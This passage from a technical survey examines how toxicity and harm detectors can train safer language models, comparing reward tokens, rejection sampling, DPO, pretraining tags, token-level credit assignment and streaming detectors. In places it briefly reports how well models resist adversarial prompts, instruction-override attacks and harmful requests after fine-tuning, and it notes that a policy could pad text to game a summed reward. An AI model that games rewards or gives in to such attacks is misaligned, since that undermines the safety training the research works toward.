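A model trained this way also learns to write toxic text when given the lowest reward token. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing the model.

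### Phrases in place of reward tokens

A model has to learn what a new reward token means during training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) instead uses phrases that a pretrained model has already seen in ordinary text. Its method, ALT, labels the five bands "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". ALT otherwise follows Quark closely, but adds a term that rewards varied token choices.

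With GPT-2 Large and the same kind of test, ALT reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.082 and a perplexity of 12.31. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report this as 62% less toxicity than PPO, but they took PPO's score of 0.218 from Lu and colleagues, who used the 2022 version of Perspective. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark's model in 2023, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without any change to the model. If PPO's score had fallen in the same proportion, to about 0.165, ALT's toxicity would be about 50% lower than PPO's. The comparison with the rescored Quark is more reliable, though the added term may explain part of ALT's lead.

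When Lu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, perplexity rose only from 12.72 to 13.29. Abadal Lloret and colleagues, however, found they needed the penalty to keep the detoxified model from writing gibberish. This may be because their extra term favours spreading probability over many tokens, which the penalty counteracts.

Another experiment compared ALT with PPO on summarising forum posts, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. A reward model scored the summaries, and GPT-4 compared the finished systems.

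| Method | Wins against PPO | Mean reward | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 3.38 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 36% | 3.52 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 50% | 3.58 | 19,000 |

Quark got a higher reward than PPO but lost most of the comparisons, so its higher training score did not carry over to another judge. ALT tied with PPO using about a sixth as many prompts. But ALT and Quark generated 96 summaries for each prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and trained on only ten per prompt. If generating and scoring texts takes most of the compute, using fewer prompts may not save any.

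Abadal Lloret and colleagues sampled many summaries per prompt, which let them sort the summaries within each prompt instead of across the whole pool. They found this crucial, probably because sorting across the pool mixes the difficulty of the prompt with the quality of the response. An insulting prompt may have no continuation in the top band, and then the model is never trained on that prompt together with the top token.

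Free-form comments worked less well than fixed phrases. Training on critiques that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for each summary did not improve the model. A label helps only if it means the same thing from one text to the next, and GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory critiques of the same summary.

### Keeping only the best texts

In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses, the program keeps those with the best scores, and the policy trains on them without the labels, as if people had written them. With a yes-or-no reward, the first update is the same as a policy-gradient step without a baseline.

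Training uses only the accepted texts, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Training makes a slur less likely only by raising the probability of the words that appear in its place. If the detector accepts a share $\alpha$ of the responses, each training text requires $1/\alpha$ samples on average, or five when the program keeps the best fifth. Accepting every response below a toxicity threshold requires fewer samples, but once 99% of responses pass, the training set is almost the same as the policy's unfiltered output.

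Lu and colleagues tested what happens when Quark trains on the top band alone. The figures come from validation prompts.

| Training texts | Reward token | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five bands | Yes | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 |
| Top band only | Yes | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 |
| Top band only | No | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 |

With the reward token, training on the top band alone gave the lowest toxicity, but the text became much less fluent. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43, which points to heavy repetition. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of texts in the top band. Including the lower bands seems to protect against this because the model continues to train on ordinary language.

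The run without a reward token is the closest to plain rejection sampling, and it removed less toxicity than PPO on the test prompts. The large difference between the two top-band runs is odd, because a reward token that never varies carries no information about the score. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the table is weak evidence about rejection sampling in general.

With newer models, rejection sampling has done better. ThinkSafe, described earlier, did better than GRPO on safety in less time, though the model was told which prompts to refuse when it wrote its training texts. Rejection sampling works well when good responses can be obtained with such a hint or from a stronger model. Without either, a single round can only make the policy's existing good responses more common.

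### Preference pairs from detector scores

A detector can also supply the training data for DPO, which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. The program takes a response $y^+$ with a good score and a response $y^-$ with a bad one. The loss follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gave the reward as $\beta \ln (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO assumes that this difference determines how likely $y^+$ is to be preferred, and minimises

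$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The update raises the log-probability of every token in $y^+$ and lowers that of every token in $y^-$, with the same weight of $\beta/2$. If the two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. For a pair such as "Your idea is bold" and "Your idea is vile", the update therefore acts only on the last word. Most pairs diverge early, and the update then acts on all the tokens after that point, including irrelevant ones.

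Unlike rejection sampling, DPO learns from bad texts as well as good ones. It ignores how far apart the two scores in a pair are, so a pair with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.03 counts as much as one with 0.02 and 0.95 unless the developer sets a minimum difference. If the detector returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a pair needs one response of each kind. A prompt whose responses all get the same label therefore yields no pairs for DPO, just as it gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

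Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, applied this idea during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. They cut documents into 128-token chunks. For each chunk, a judge model scores the original text, a stronger model's rewrite, and several attempts by the policy. They then either pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest for DPO or train on the highest alone with the ordinary loss. They leave the preceding text unchanged, even if it is abusive, so the policy learns to continue unsafe text safely.

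With a Llama 2 model of 1.4 billion weights, the method improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary continued pretraining, and by 14.4% when training started from scratch. These gains come from the whole method, including the rewriting, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The judge also took a lot of compute, since it assessed each of the policy's attempts five times for safety and five times for quality.

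Tan and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, because DPO can learn from texts that the policy did not write, such as the originals and the rewrites, while GRPO is designed for the policy's own samples. They also cite earlier work in which DPO on freshly sampled pairs performed about as well as GRPO.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared ALT with a publicly available DPO model on dialogue. After 20 rounds, ALT gave fewer harmful responses and came close to the DPO model in helpfulness. However, the judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also written ALT's training labels.

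### Tags during pretraining

The sorted texts need not come from the policy. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used Detoxify to score every sentence in a training set of 3.3 billion tokens. They put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. Then they trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch with the ordinary loss, and had it write after the "good" tag. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis on this work, adds that they blocked both tags while the model was writing so that it could not switch to "bad".

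The average toxicity of the model's unprompted text was 0.0011, against 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Detoxify supplied both the tags and these scores. Korbak and colleagues tested other uses of the same scores:

- Filtering out the most toxic documents was a strong alternative, but it discards whatever else those documents could have taught.
- Weighting each sentence by its exponentiated reward, $e^{R/\beta}$, reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model less capable.
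- Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, resisted hostile prompts best but did badly on a test of text comprehension.

The model trained with tags was about as capable as one pretrained in the ordinary way, because it still learned from the toxic documents. It remained vulnerable to an adversary. Its toxicity kept rising over ten rounds in which another language model searched for provocative prompts, although it stayed up to ten times lower than after ordinary pretraining.

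Tagging doesn't require sampling from the policy, but the detector has to score the whole training set. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation of training it on that token. Korbak and colleagues used a detector as large as their language model, so scoring added about a third to the training computation. With the same detector and a language model of 7.5 billion weights, scoring would add about 0.6%.

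Korbak and colleagues found that introducing the tags early in training helped. On a parallel task of keeping personal information out of the text, a model trained with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models trained with tags only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a finished model, but left out the results because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. They gave no figures or details of the tuning, so this is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare today.

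In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion weights. They inserted a warning tag at 5% of positions throughout unsafe passages and left safe passages untagged. The model learns to predict the tag, so the probability it assigns to the tag after any prefix estimates how likely the text is to be unsafe. As the model generates text, their search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations with the highest tag probability.

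After the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded against the model trained with tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% against the model trained with tags only in later fine-tuning. The first model's lower rate seems to be only partly due to tags. Rewritten versions of harmful documents, examples of refusals and lessons on ethics had already cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% before tags were added, so the tags probably account for the last 12 points. Training only on the safest documents raised the rate to 43.8%, presumably because the model had no harmful text in its training data and had not learned how to respond to it.

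Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why a label helps when the prompt itself is abusive. An ordinary model has to infer from the prefix what kind of text it is continuing:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_f p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $f$ is the kind of text. Suppose a slur has a probability of 0.1 in toxic documents and 0.0001 in clean ones. After a polite opening, the model might assign a 1% chance to the document being toxic, so the slur has a probability of about 0.001. An abusive prompt could raise that chance to 80%, and the slur's probability to 0.08. If the text is labelled clean, the second factor disappears and the probability stays at 0.0001. This holds only if the model relies more on the label than on the surrounding text, so Castillo and colleagues spliced unrelated passages together during training, which made the preceding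 text a less reliable guide than the label. They also fed the labels in through a separate part of the network that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts that overrode ordinary instructions in comparable models.

Labels also work at a larger scale. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled documents by quality rather than toxicity, from "low" to "high", and pretrained a model with 7.5 billion weights on them. Its average score on general benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In fine-tuning on carefully selected texts, the gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the smaller differences in quality among such texts.

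The main practical drawback of tagging in pretraining is that the developer must choose the labels before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who later changes the definition of toxicity, or finds a fault in the detector, would have to score the data and pretrain the model again. With Quark or DPO, the developer can switch to a new detector and repeat only the fine-tuning. Castillo and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of having to repeat pretraining by replacing the two tags with 844 features of meaning, extracted from the internals of another language model, which a developer can combine to describe a new target.

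## Dividing a full-text score among sentences and tokens

GRPO and Quark treat all tokens in a text alike. A developer can get more detailed feedback from the same detector by estimating how much each part of a text contributed to the text's score. Most methods for this leave the detector unchanged, and none needs people to label sentences or words.

### Rewarding the change in score

The simplest method scores the text again after each sentence and uses the change as the reward. If $D$ is the detector's toxicity score and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the sentences, the reward for sentence $j$ is

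$$r_j = D(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - D(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Suppose the toxicity is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. If the empty text counts as 0, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. The second sentence gets most of the penalty, and the third gets a small reward for lowering the toxicity. The three rewards add up to −0.55, which is minus the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel.

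When rewards arrive at several points, PPO credits each token only with the rewards that come after it. In this example, the tokens of the first sentence get a total of −0.55, those of the second −0.50 and those of the third +0.05. With a single reward at the end, all of them would get −0.55. The third sentence is no longer penalized for the second, but the first still is, because it may have led to the second.

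Scoring each sentence separately and adding the scores would change the policy's objective. Three sentences with a toxicity of 0.2 each would receive a total penalty of 0.6 even if the detector gave the whole text 0.2, so the policy could increase its reward by writing less. If each sentence instead received a reward of 1 minus its toxicity, the policy could increase its reward by adding harmless sentences. Zhang describes PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that prevents such padding by counting only the worst step still to come.

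### Why the goal stays the same

Rewarding changes in a score is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restate their theorem for language models. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every prefix $s$. When the policy extends $s$ to $s'$, pay it an extra reward of

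$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, a policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is also optimal without them.

Language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1. The extra rewards for a text then add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. The starting potential depends only on the prompt, which the policy cannot change. If finished texts have a potential of zero, the extra rewards therefore shift the total by the same amount for every response to a given prompt.

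The sentence rewards above come from taking a single reward of $-D(y)$ at the end and setting the potential of each unfinished text to minus its toxicity score. Each policy's expected total reward stays the same apart from that fixed shift, so only the timing of the feedback changes.

The effect on the policy gradient is easy to see. For a token in sentence $j$, the later rewards add up to

$$-D(y) + D(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

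The second term depends only on text the policy had already written, so it acts as a baseline and can reduce the noise. In effect, the detector serves as a crude value model that predicts the finished text will be as toxic as the text so far.

The extra rewards can help PPO only while its value model is inaccurate, because with a perfect value model they would cancel out of every advantage. They would not help group methods that add up a response's rewards and give every token the same advantage, because the totals have not changed.

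### An experiment with sentence rewards

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested sentence rewards on detoxification. They trained GPT-2 Large with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of up to 48 tokens. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, equal to 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score. The other received a reward after each sentence, based on the change in the score. The results are averages over three runs. Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, so the figures are lower than in tests that use 25 continuations. DExperts and GeDi both steer the choice of tokens during generation.

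| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The single reward reduced toxicity by 32% and the sentence rewards reduced it by 58%, with almost no loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence rewards. The program had to query Perspective after every sentence, but a 48-token continuation probably contains only two or three sentences, so this added few queries.

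One or two extra rewards per text helped a surprising amount. The way PPO computes advantages may partly explain this. PPO weights the value model's prediction error $k$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^k$, and a common choice for $\lambda$ is 0.95. A reward at the end of 48 tokens reaches the first token directly with a weight of only 0.09, and the rest of its influence comes through the value model's predictions. At the end of a 16-token sentence, the weight is 0.46. Wu and colleagues also used the smallest GPT-2 as the value model to save memory, and extra rewards should help most when the value model is weak.

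The comparison has gaps. The single reward included a constant of 1 that the sentence rewards lacked. If a new value model predicts values near zero, the reward for almost every text would at first exceed the prediction, which may have slowed learning in the single-reward version. Wu and colleagues also did not try dividing the final score equally among the sentences, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of giving rewards earlier from that of penalizing the right sentences. Perspective also supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

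### Scoring the text after every token

Applying the same idea to single tokens means scoring a new prefix each time the policy writes one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, do this in a method called TOLE. They start from the ratio in Bayes' rule that Quark learns implicitly, which compares the chance of a good text before and after a token. For the reward they use the difference instead of the ratio, and pass it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

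$$r_t = \sigma\big(p(c \mid y_{\le t}) - p(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the class the developer wants, such as "harmless". A word that lowers the probability of "harmless" from 0.95 to 0.40 gets a reward of $\sigma(-0.55)$, which is about 0.37, while a word that leaves the probability unchanged gets 0.50.

TOLE then adds noise to the rewards by sorting all recent rewards into bands and moving each one by a random amount within its band. A reward of 0.42 in a band from 0.40 to 0.45 might become 0.44. This preserves the order of the bands but hides small differences that may reflect only the classifier's quirks. In a test on positive and negative sentiment, training on the raw rewards made the text less varied and reduced the share of texts with the right sentiment.

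TOLE changes the original objective. It multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward and leaves out all later rewards, so the policy learns to choose words that improve the score immediately. A harmless phrase that tends to lead to abuse ten words later gets no penalty for it. If a writer quotes an insult to condemn it, the quoted words get the full penalty, whatever comes next.

For detoxification, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on comments published by Jigsaw and used Perspective only for testing. They needed only the classifier's probabilities. TOLE brought GPT-2 Large to an average maximum toxicity of 0.206 and a perplexity of 15.45. In their own runs of the older methods, Quark reached a toxicity of 0.237 and a perplexity of 17.23, and PPO reached 0.288 and 18.22.

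Lu and colleagues had reported lower toxicity for both older methods, probably because they used Perspective for both training and testing. All three methods in the newer comparison seem likely to have used the same classifier. If so, TOLE's lead is real, but it applies to training on one detector and testing on another.

The best evidence that token rewards themselves helped comes from the sentiment test. When Li and colleagues gave every token the whole text's score and left the rest of TOLE unchanged, training became much slower.

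TOLE can also combine several detectors. A small network takes the language model's internal vector for each token and outputs a weight for each detector's reward at that token. In restaurant reviews with a required sentiment and cuisine, using these weights instead of a plain average raised cuisine accuracy from 78.7% to 86.3% but lowered sentiment accuracy from 93.7% to 91.3%.

### Reading every prefix score in one pass

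A detector that reads from left to right can score every prefix of a text in one pass. Many reward models read this way. They consist of a language model with a final layer that turns the vector at the last token into a score. The network also computes a vector at every other token, but the final layer normally doesn't use those.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the final layer to all of these vectors. The vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so each result is the score of a prefix. With $R$ as the reward model's score for prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward for a token is

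$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

RED's rewards add up to $R(x, y)$ minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so RED preserves the objective by the same shaping argument as before. Li and colleagues reuse the reward model's existing final layer and train nothing new, although Zhang's survey describes RED as training a small probe on that model's internal vectors.

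RED adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the detector's weights and a network that can score every prefix of a text in one run. It does not suit RoBERTa classifiers, which process text in both directions, so the vector at each word also reflects the words that follow. A guard model that generates its verdict after the reply would need a separate run for every prefix.

For safety, Li and colleagues applied RED to two models trained on the SafeRLHF data, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. In some runs the reward was half the difference between the two scores, and in others the program adjusted the weight on harm during training. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

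| Base model and training | Full-text score | RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, fixed weight | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, adjusted weight | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, RLOO, fixed weight | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, fixed weight | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, adjusted weight | 51.6 | 57.3 |

RED increased safety by 5 to 7 points in three of the four PPO comparisons, but made the RLOO model less safe. That model became more helpful, but its harm score rose more. Training was supposed to raise half the difference between the two scores, but this fell from 0.28 before reinforcement learning to 0.24 with ordinary RLOO and to 0.11 with RLOO and RED. Preserving the objective keeps the best policy the same, but does not ensure that training gets closer to it.

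The safety figures appear to come from the same harm model that supplied the training signal. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained models with the starting model and count any harmful response as a loss. For LLaMA3-8B with an adjusted weight, RED raised the share of wins from 33.0% to 39.5%, but it also raised the share of losses from 21.5% to 29.0%.

### Dividing the score by attention

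Chan and colleagues also start from the detector's internal workings, but they use its attention weights. Most detectors, like nearly all current language models, are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a token's new vector is a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1.

Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), looks at the last layer, where the detector forms the vector from which it computes the score. It averages the attention weights over the layer's parallel parts and rescales them so that the weights $\alpha_i$ of the response's tokens add up to 1. Each token then gets its share of the score $R$:

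$$r_i = \beta\,\alpha_i\,R(x,y) \;+\; (1-\beta)\,R(x,y)\;\text{if } i \text{ is the last token}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the program distributes the whole score among the tokens. If "Your idea is vile" has a reward of −0.95 and its tokens have attention weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60, the token rewards are −0.095, −0.19, −0.095 and −0.57.

Because attention weights are never negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the total. This method therefore cannot reward a kind sentence and penalize a cruel one in the same text. The zero point of the score also matters. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity, the example above gets +0.05, and "vile" receives the largest positive share, 0.03. Prefix differences avoid this problem because a constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction.

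ABC requires access to the detector's weights, and the detector must split text into the same tokens as the policy. The detector already computes the attention weights, so using them adds almost no computation. Chan and colleagues did not test the method on toxicity. They compared it with giving a single reward at the end and with dividing the reward equally among all tokens, and measured the average reward during training.

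| Task | Single reward | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal shares achieved 86% of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews. Training with a single reward often failed on reviews of 90 tokens or more, while training with equal shares or ABC remained stable. Earlier rewards seem to help training on long texts even when the score is divided arbitrarily.

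### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide a joint result fairly among the players. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the parts of a text as the players. They ask how much the score changes when a part joins a set of other parts, and average this over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. For a text with $N$ parts, where $v(S)$ is the score of a text that contains only the parts in the set $S$, the reward for part $i$ is

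$$r_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a text quotes an insult and then condemns it. The quotation alone has a toxicity of 0.6, the condemnation alone 0, and the two together 0.2. If the score is the negative of toxicity, the quotation changes it by −0.6 when added first and by −0.2 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.4. The condemnation changes the score by 0 when added first and by +0.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is +0.2. The two values sum to −0.2, the score of the whole text. Prefix differences would instead give the quotation −0.6 and the condemnation +0.4.

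SCAR can therefore give some parts a positive reward and others a negative one, and it needs only the detector's scores. But the number of sets to score doubles with each added part. Four sentences make 16 sets, and 20 tokens make more than a million. Cao and colleagues reduce the work by grouping words into phrases and using an approximation, the Owen value, that mostly adds or removes whole groups of parts. The number of detector calls then grows with the square of the number of parts. On a summarising task with a 1-billion-weight model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases.

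SCAR has no results on toxicity. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it reached an average reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 for a single reward at the end and 7.73 for equal shares. On a dialogue task that measured helpfulness, the averages were 7.31 for SCAR, 6.93 for a single reward at the end and 6.17 for equal shares.

### When a division uses later words

ABC and SCAR divide a text's reward into parts that add up to the original total, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that the best policy stays the same. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the reward-shaping theorem. But the potential function they use includes the score of the finished text, which a prefix does not determine, so the argument from equal totals is safer.

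Even when the token rewards add up to the full-text score, the PPO update can still be wrong. PPO does not credit a token with rewards that came before it, which is harmless as long as the token cannot affect those rewards. Prefix differences meet this condition because each one depends only on the text so far. Attention shares and Shapley values are computed from the finished text, so a later token can change an earlier reward.

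In the example above, adding the condemnation improved the total by 0.4, from −0.6 to −0.2. SCAR gives the words of the condemnation only +0.2. It assigns the other 0.2 to the quotation, raising its value from −0.6 to −0.4, even though the policy had already written the quotation before it added the condemnation. The update for the condemnation is therefore half as strong as it should be.

A more extreme division would put the whole score on the first token. The token scores would still add up to the full-text score, but the model would get no training signal from the detector for later tokens. Both methods allow part of the score to stay at the end, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

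### Letting a language model mark the offending words

A language model can point out the offending words itself. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, give a second model, the critic, a definition of toxic language, three worked examples and the policy's text. The critic lists the toxic passages. Each token in a marked passage gets a reward of −1, with a weight of 0.5, and the last token of the text also gets 1 minus Perspective's score:

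$$r_t = 0.5\,m_t + \big(1 - D(y)\big)\;\text{if } t \text{ is the last token}$$

Here $m_t$ is −1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. The method, RELC, works with any detector, even one that returns only a label, because the critic takes the text as input, not the detector's internals.

RELC changes the objective by adding the critic's judgement to the detector's score. If each marked token adds −0.5, a text with a toxicity of 0.6 and three marked tokens has a total reward of 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1. A harmless text with a toxicity of 0.05 and four tokens marked by mistake gets almost the same reward, 0.95 − 2.0 = −1.05. With these weights, the critic's mistakes can easily outweigh the detector's score.

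Cao and colleagues tested RELC on the same non-toxic prompts that Lu and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 critiqued the texts written by GPT-2 Large, and Llama 2 critiqued its own.

| Policy | Training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | PPO | 0.179 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | PPO with marks | 0.125 | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | PPO | 0.276 | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | PPO with marks | 0.176 | 3.7% |

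The marks hardly affected fluency for GPT-2 Large, whose perplexity rose from 11.49 to 11.72. The Llama 2 result is more interesting because the model improved without help from a stronger model. It also reached lower toxicity than plain PPO for the same total computation, including the critic's.

In Wu and colleagues' setting, RELC reached a toxicity of 0.050, against 0.081 for sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues published the same 0.081 figure in 2023, so a later change in Perspective may explain part of the gap. GPT-3.5 also added information about what is offensive that sentence rewards from Perspective alone cannot supply.

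### Whether the division shows what caused the score

The main objection to these methods is that the way they divide a score may not show what caused it. An attention weight measures how strongly one layer draws on a token's vector. By the last layer, that vector also contains information from other words, so a large weight on one token may reflect something elsewhere in the text. In an example from the SCAR paper, ABC assigned much of the reward for a film review to the final full stop and almost none to the words that expressed the opinion.

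Results with ABC are mixed too. In the general question-answering test that Li and colleagues ran for RED, LLaMA-7B reached an average reward of 1.46 with plain PPO but −0.43 with ABC. LLaMA3-8B reached 3.97 with plain PPO and 2.48 with ABC, slightly below the 2.51 it scored before reinforcement learning.

Shapley values measure changes in the score directly, but they depend on what replaces the missing parts. Cao and colleagues would ideally let the policy fill the gaps, but for practical reasons they leave them blank. Suppose the detector gives "Those people are animals" a toxicity of 0.9, "Those … are animals" 0.7, and any version without "animals" 0. The rewards are then −0.8 for "animals" and −0.1 for "people". Now suppose the policy would fill the gap left by "people" with "people" or "cats" with equal probability, and the sentence about cats scores 0. The toxicity with that gap filled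 would average 0.45. The rewards would then be −0.675 for "animals" and −0.225 for "people", if versions without "animals" still score 0.

Prefix differences have a similar weakness. They assign the whole drop in score to the word that completes the insult, although an earlier word may have been just as necessary. They also require the detector to score unfinished text, which it was not built to do.

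Even arbitrary divisions, such as equal shares, can improve training, so better results do not show that a division credits the right tokens. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. The noise was as large as the normal variation of the rewards within a text, but the model still did better than with a single reward.

In a more informative test, part of the GPT-2 experiment with RELC, Cao and colleagues assigned the extra rewards to random tokens at about the same rate as the critic had. The benefit disappeared, so the position of the rewards mattered, at least with a method that adds to the total reward instead of dividing it.

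Zhang treats scores from critics and other models as stand-ins for credit until someone checks them against real continuations. A developer can check a single word by having the policy finish the text many times with the word and many times with an alternative, then comparing the average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 continuations of each kind give the difference to within about 0.08. This is practical for a sample of words but takes far too much computation to do for every token.

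VinePPO, another method in Zhang's survey, uses continuations during training, and its developers tested it on mathematical problems. At each chosen point in a response, the policy writes several continuations, and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction. If VinePPO were applied to toxicity, the detector would need to score only finished texts. With eight continuations at each of three points, the policy would have to write 24 additional texts for every response, and the detector would have to score them.

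## Detectors that judge tokens and unfinished text

The methods above get token-level signals out of detectors trained on complete texts. A developer can instead build a detector that judges a text while the language model is still writing it. Most of these streaming detectors protect users of chatbots, which display their replies word by word. A detector that waits for the end of a reply either delays the reply or lets the user read harmful text before flagging it. A streaming detector's scores could also guide training, but their use depends on what they measure.

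### Two questions about an unfinished text

A detector that reads a prefix can judge whether the text is already harmful or predict whether the finished text will be. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the first task boundary detection and the second forecasting. Their example is a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may call them safe, but most continuations would be harmful. A boundary detector may also flag a quoted threat that the writer goes on to condemn, even though the finished text is not harmful.

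Kavumba and colleagues define the forecast for a prefix as

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim q}\big[D(x, y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the harm score, from 0 to 1, that a full-text detector gives the finished reply, and $q$ is a distribution over continuations. If $q$ is the policy itself and the reward is $1 - D$, the forecast is 1 minus a value model's prediction. A token that raises the forecast therefore has a negative advantage equal in size to the increase.

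A text that has become harmful usually stays harmful, so boundary labels mark all its later tokens "unsafe" too. If a 100-token reply becomes harmful at token 40, a penalty on every "unsafe" token would apply to 61 tokens, although the last 60 may have made the reply no worse.

Kavumba and colleagues created training targets for their forecaster, StreamGuard, by having four language models each write four continuations of a prefix. Qwen3Guard scored the 16 finished replies, and their average score became the target. If Qwen3Guard labelled 12 of them unsafe, the target would be 0.75, with a sampling error of about 0.11. StreamGuard learned to predict these targets from the prefix alone, so it needs no continuations once it is in use.

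A developer may want to train a policy other than the four models. As that policy becomes safer, its continuations will be harmful less often than forecast. By the reward-shaping argument, rewarding the policy for changes in an outdated forecast would still not change which policy is best, as long as the full-text reward determines the total at the end.

### Why an ordinary detector fails on prefixes

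The simplest streaming detector would be an ordinary one that runs again after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* by training several networks to classify complete replies as harmful or benign and then running them on every prefix. A reply counted as harmful once enough prefixes had scored above a threshold. The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign replies, in percent. The last column shows the Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues built for unfinished text on the same networks.

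| Network | Complete replies | Every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion weights | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

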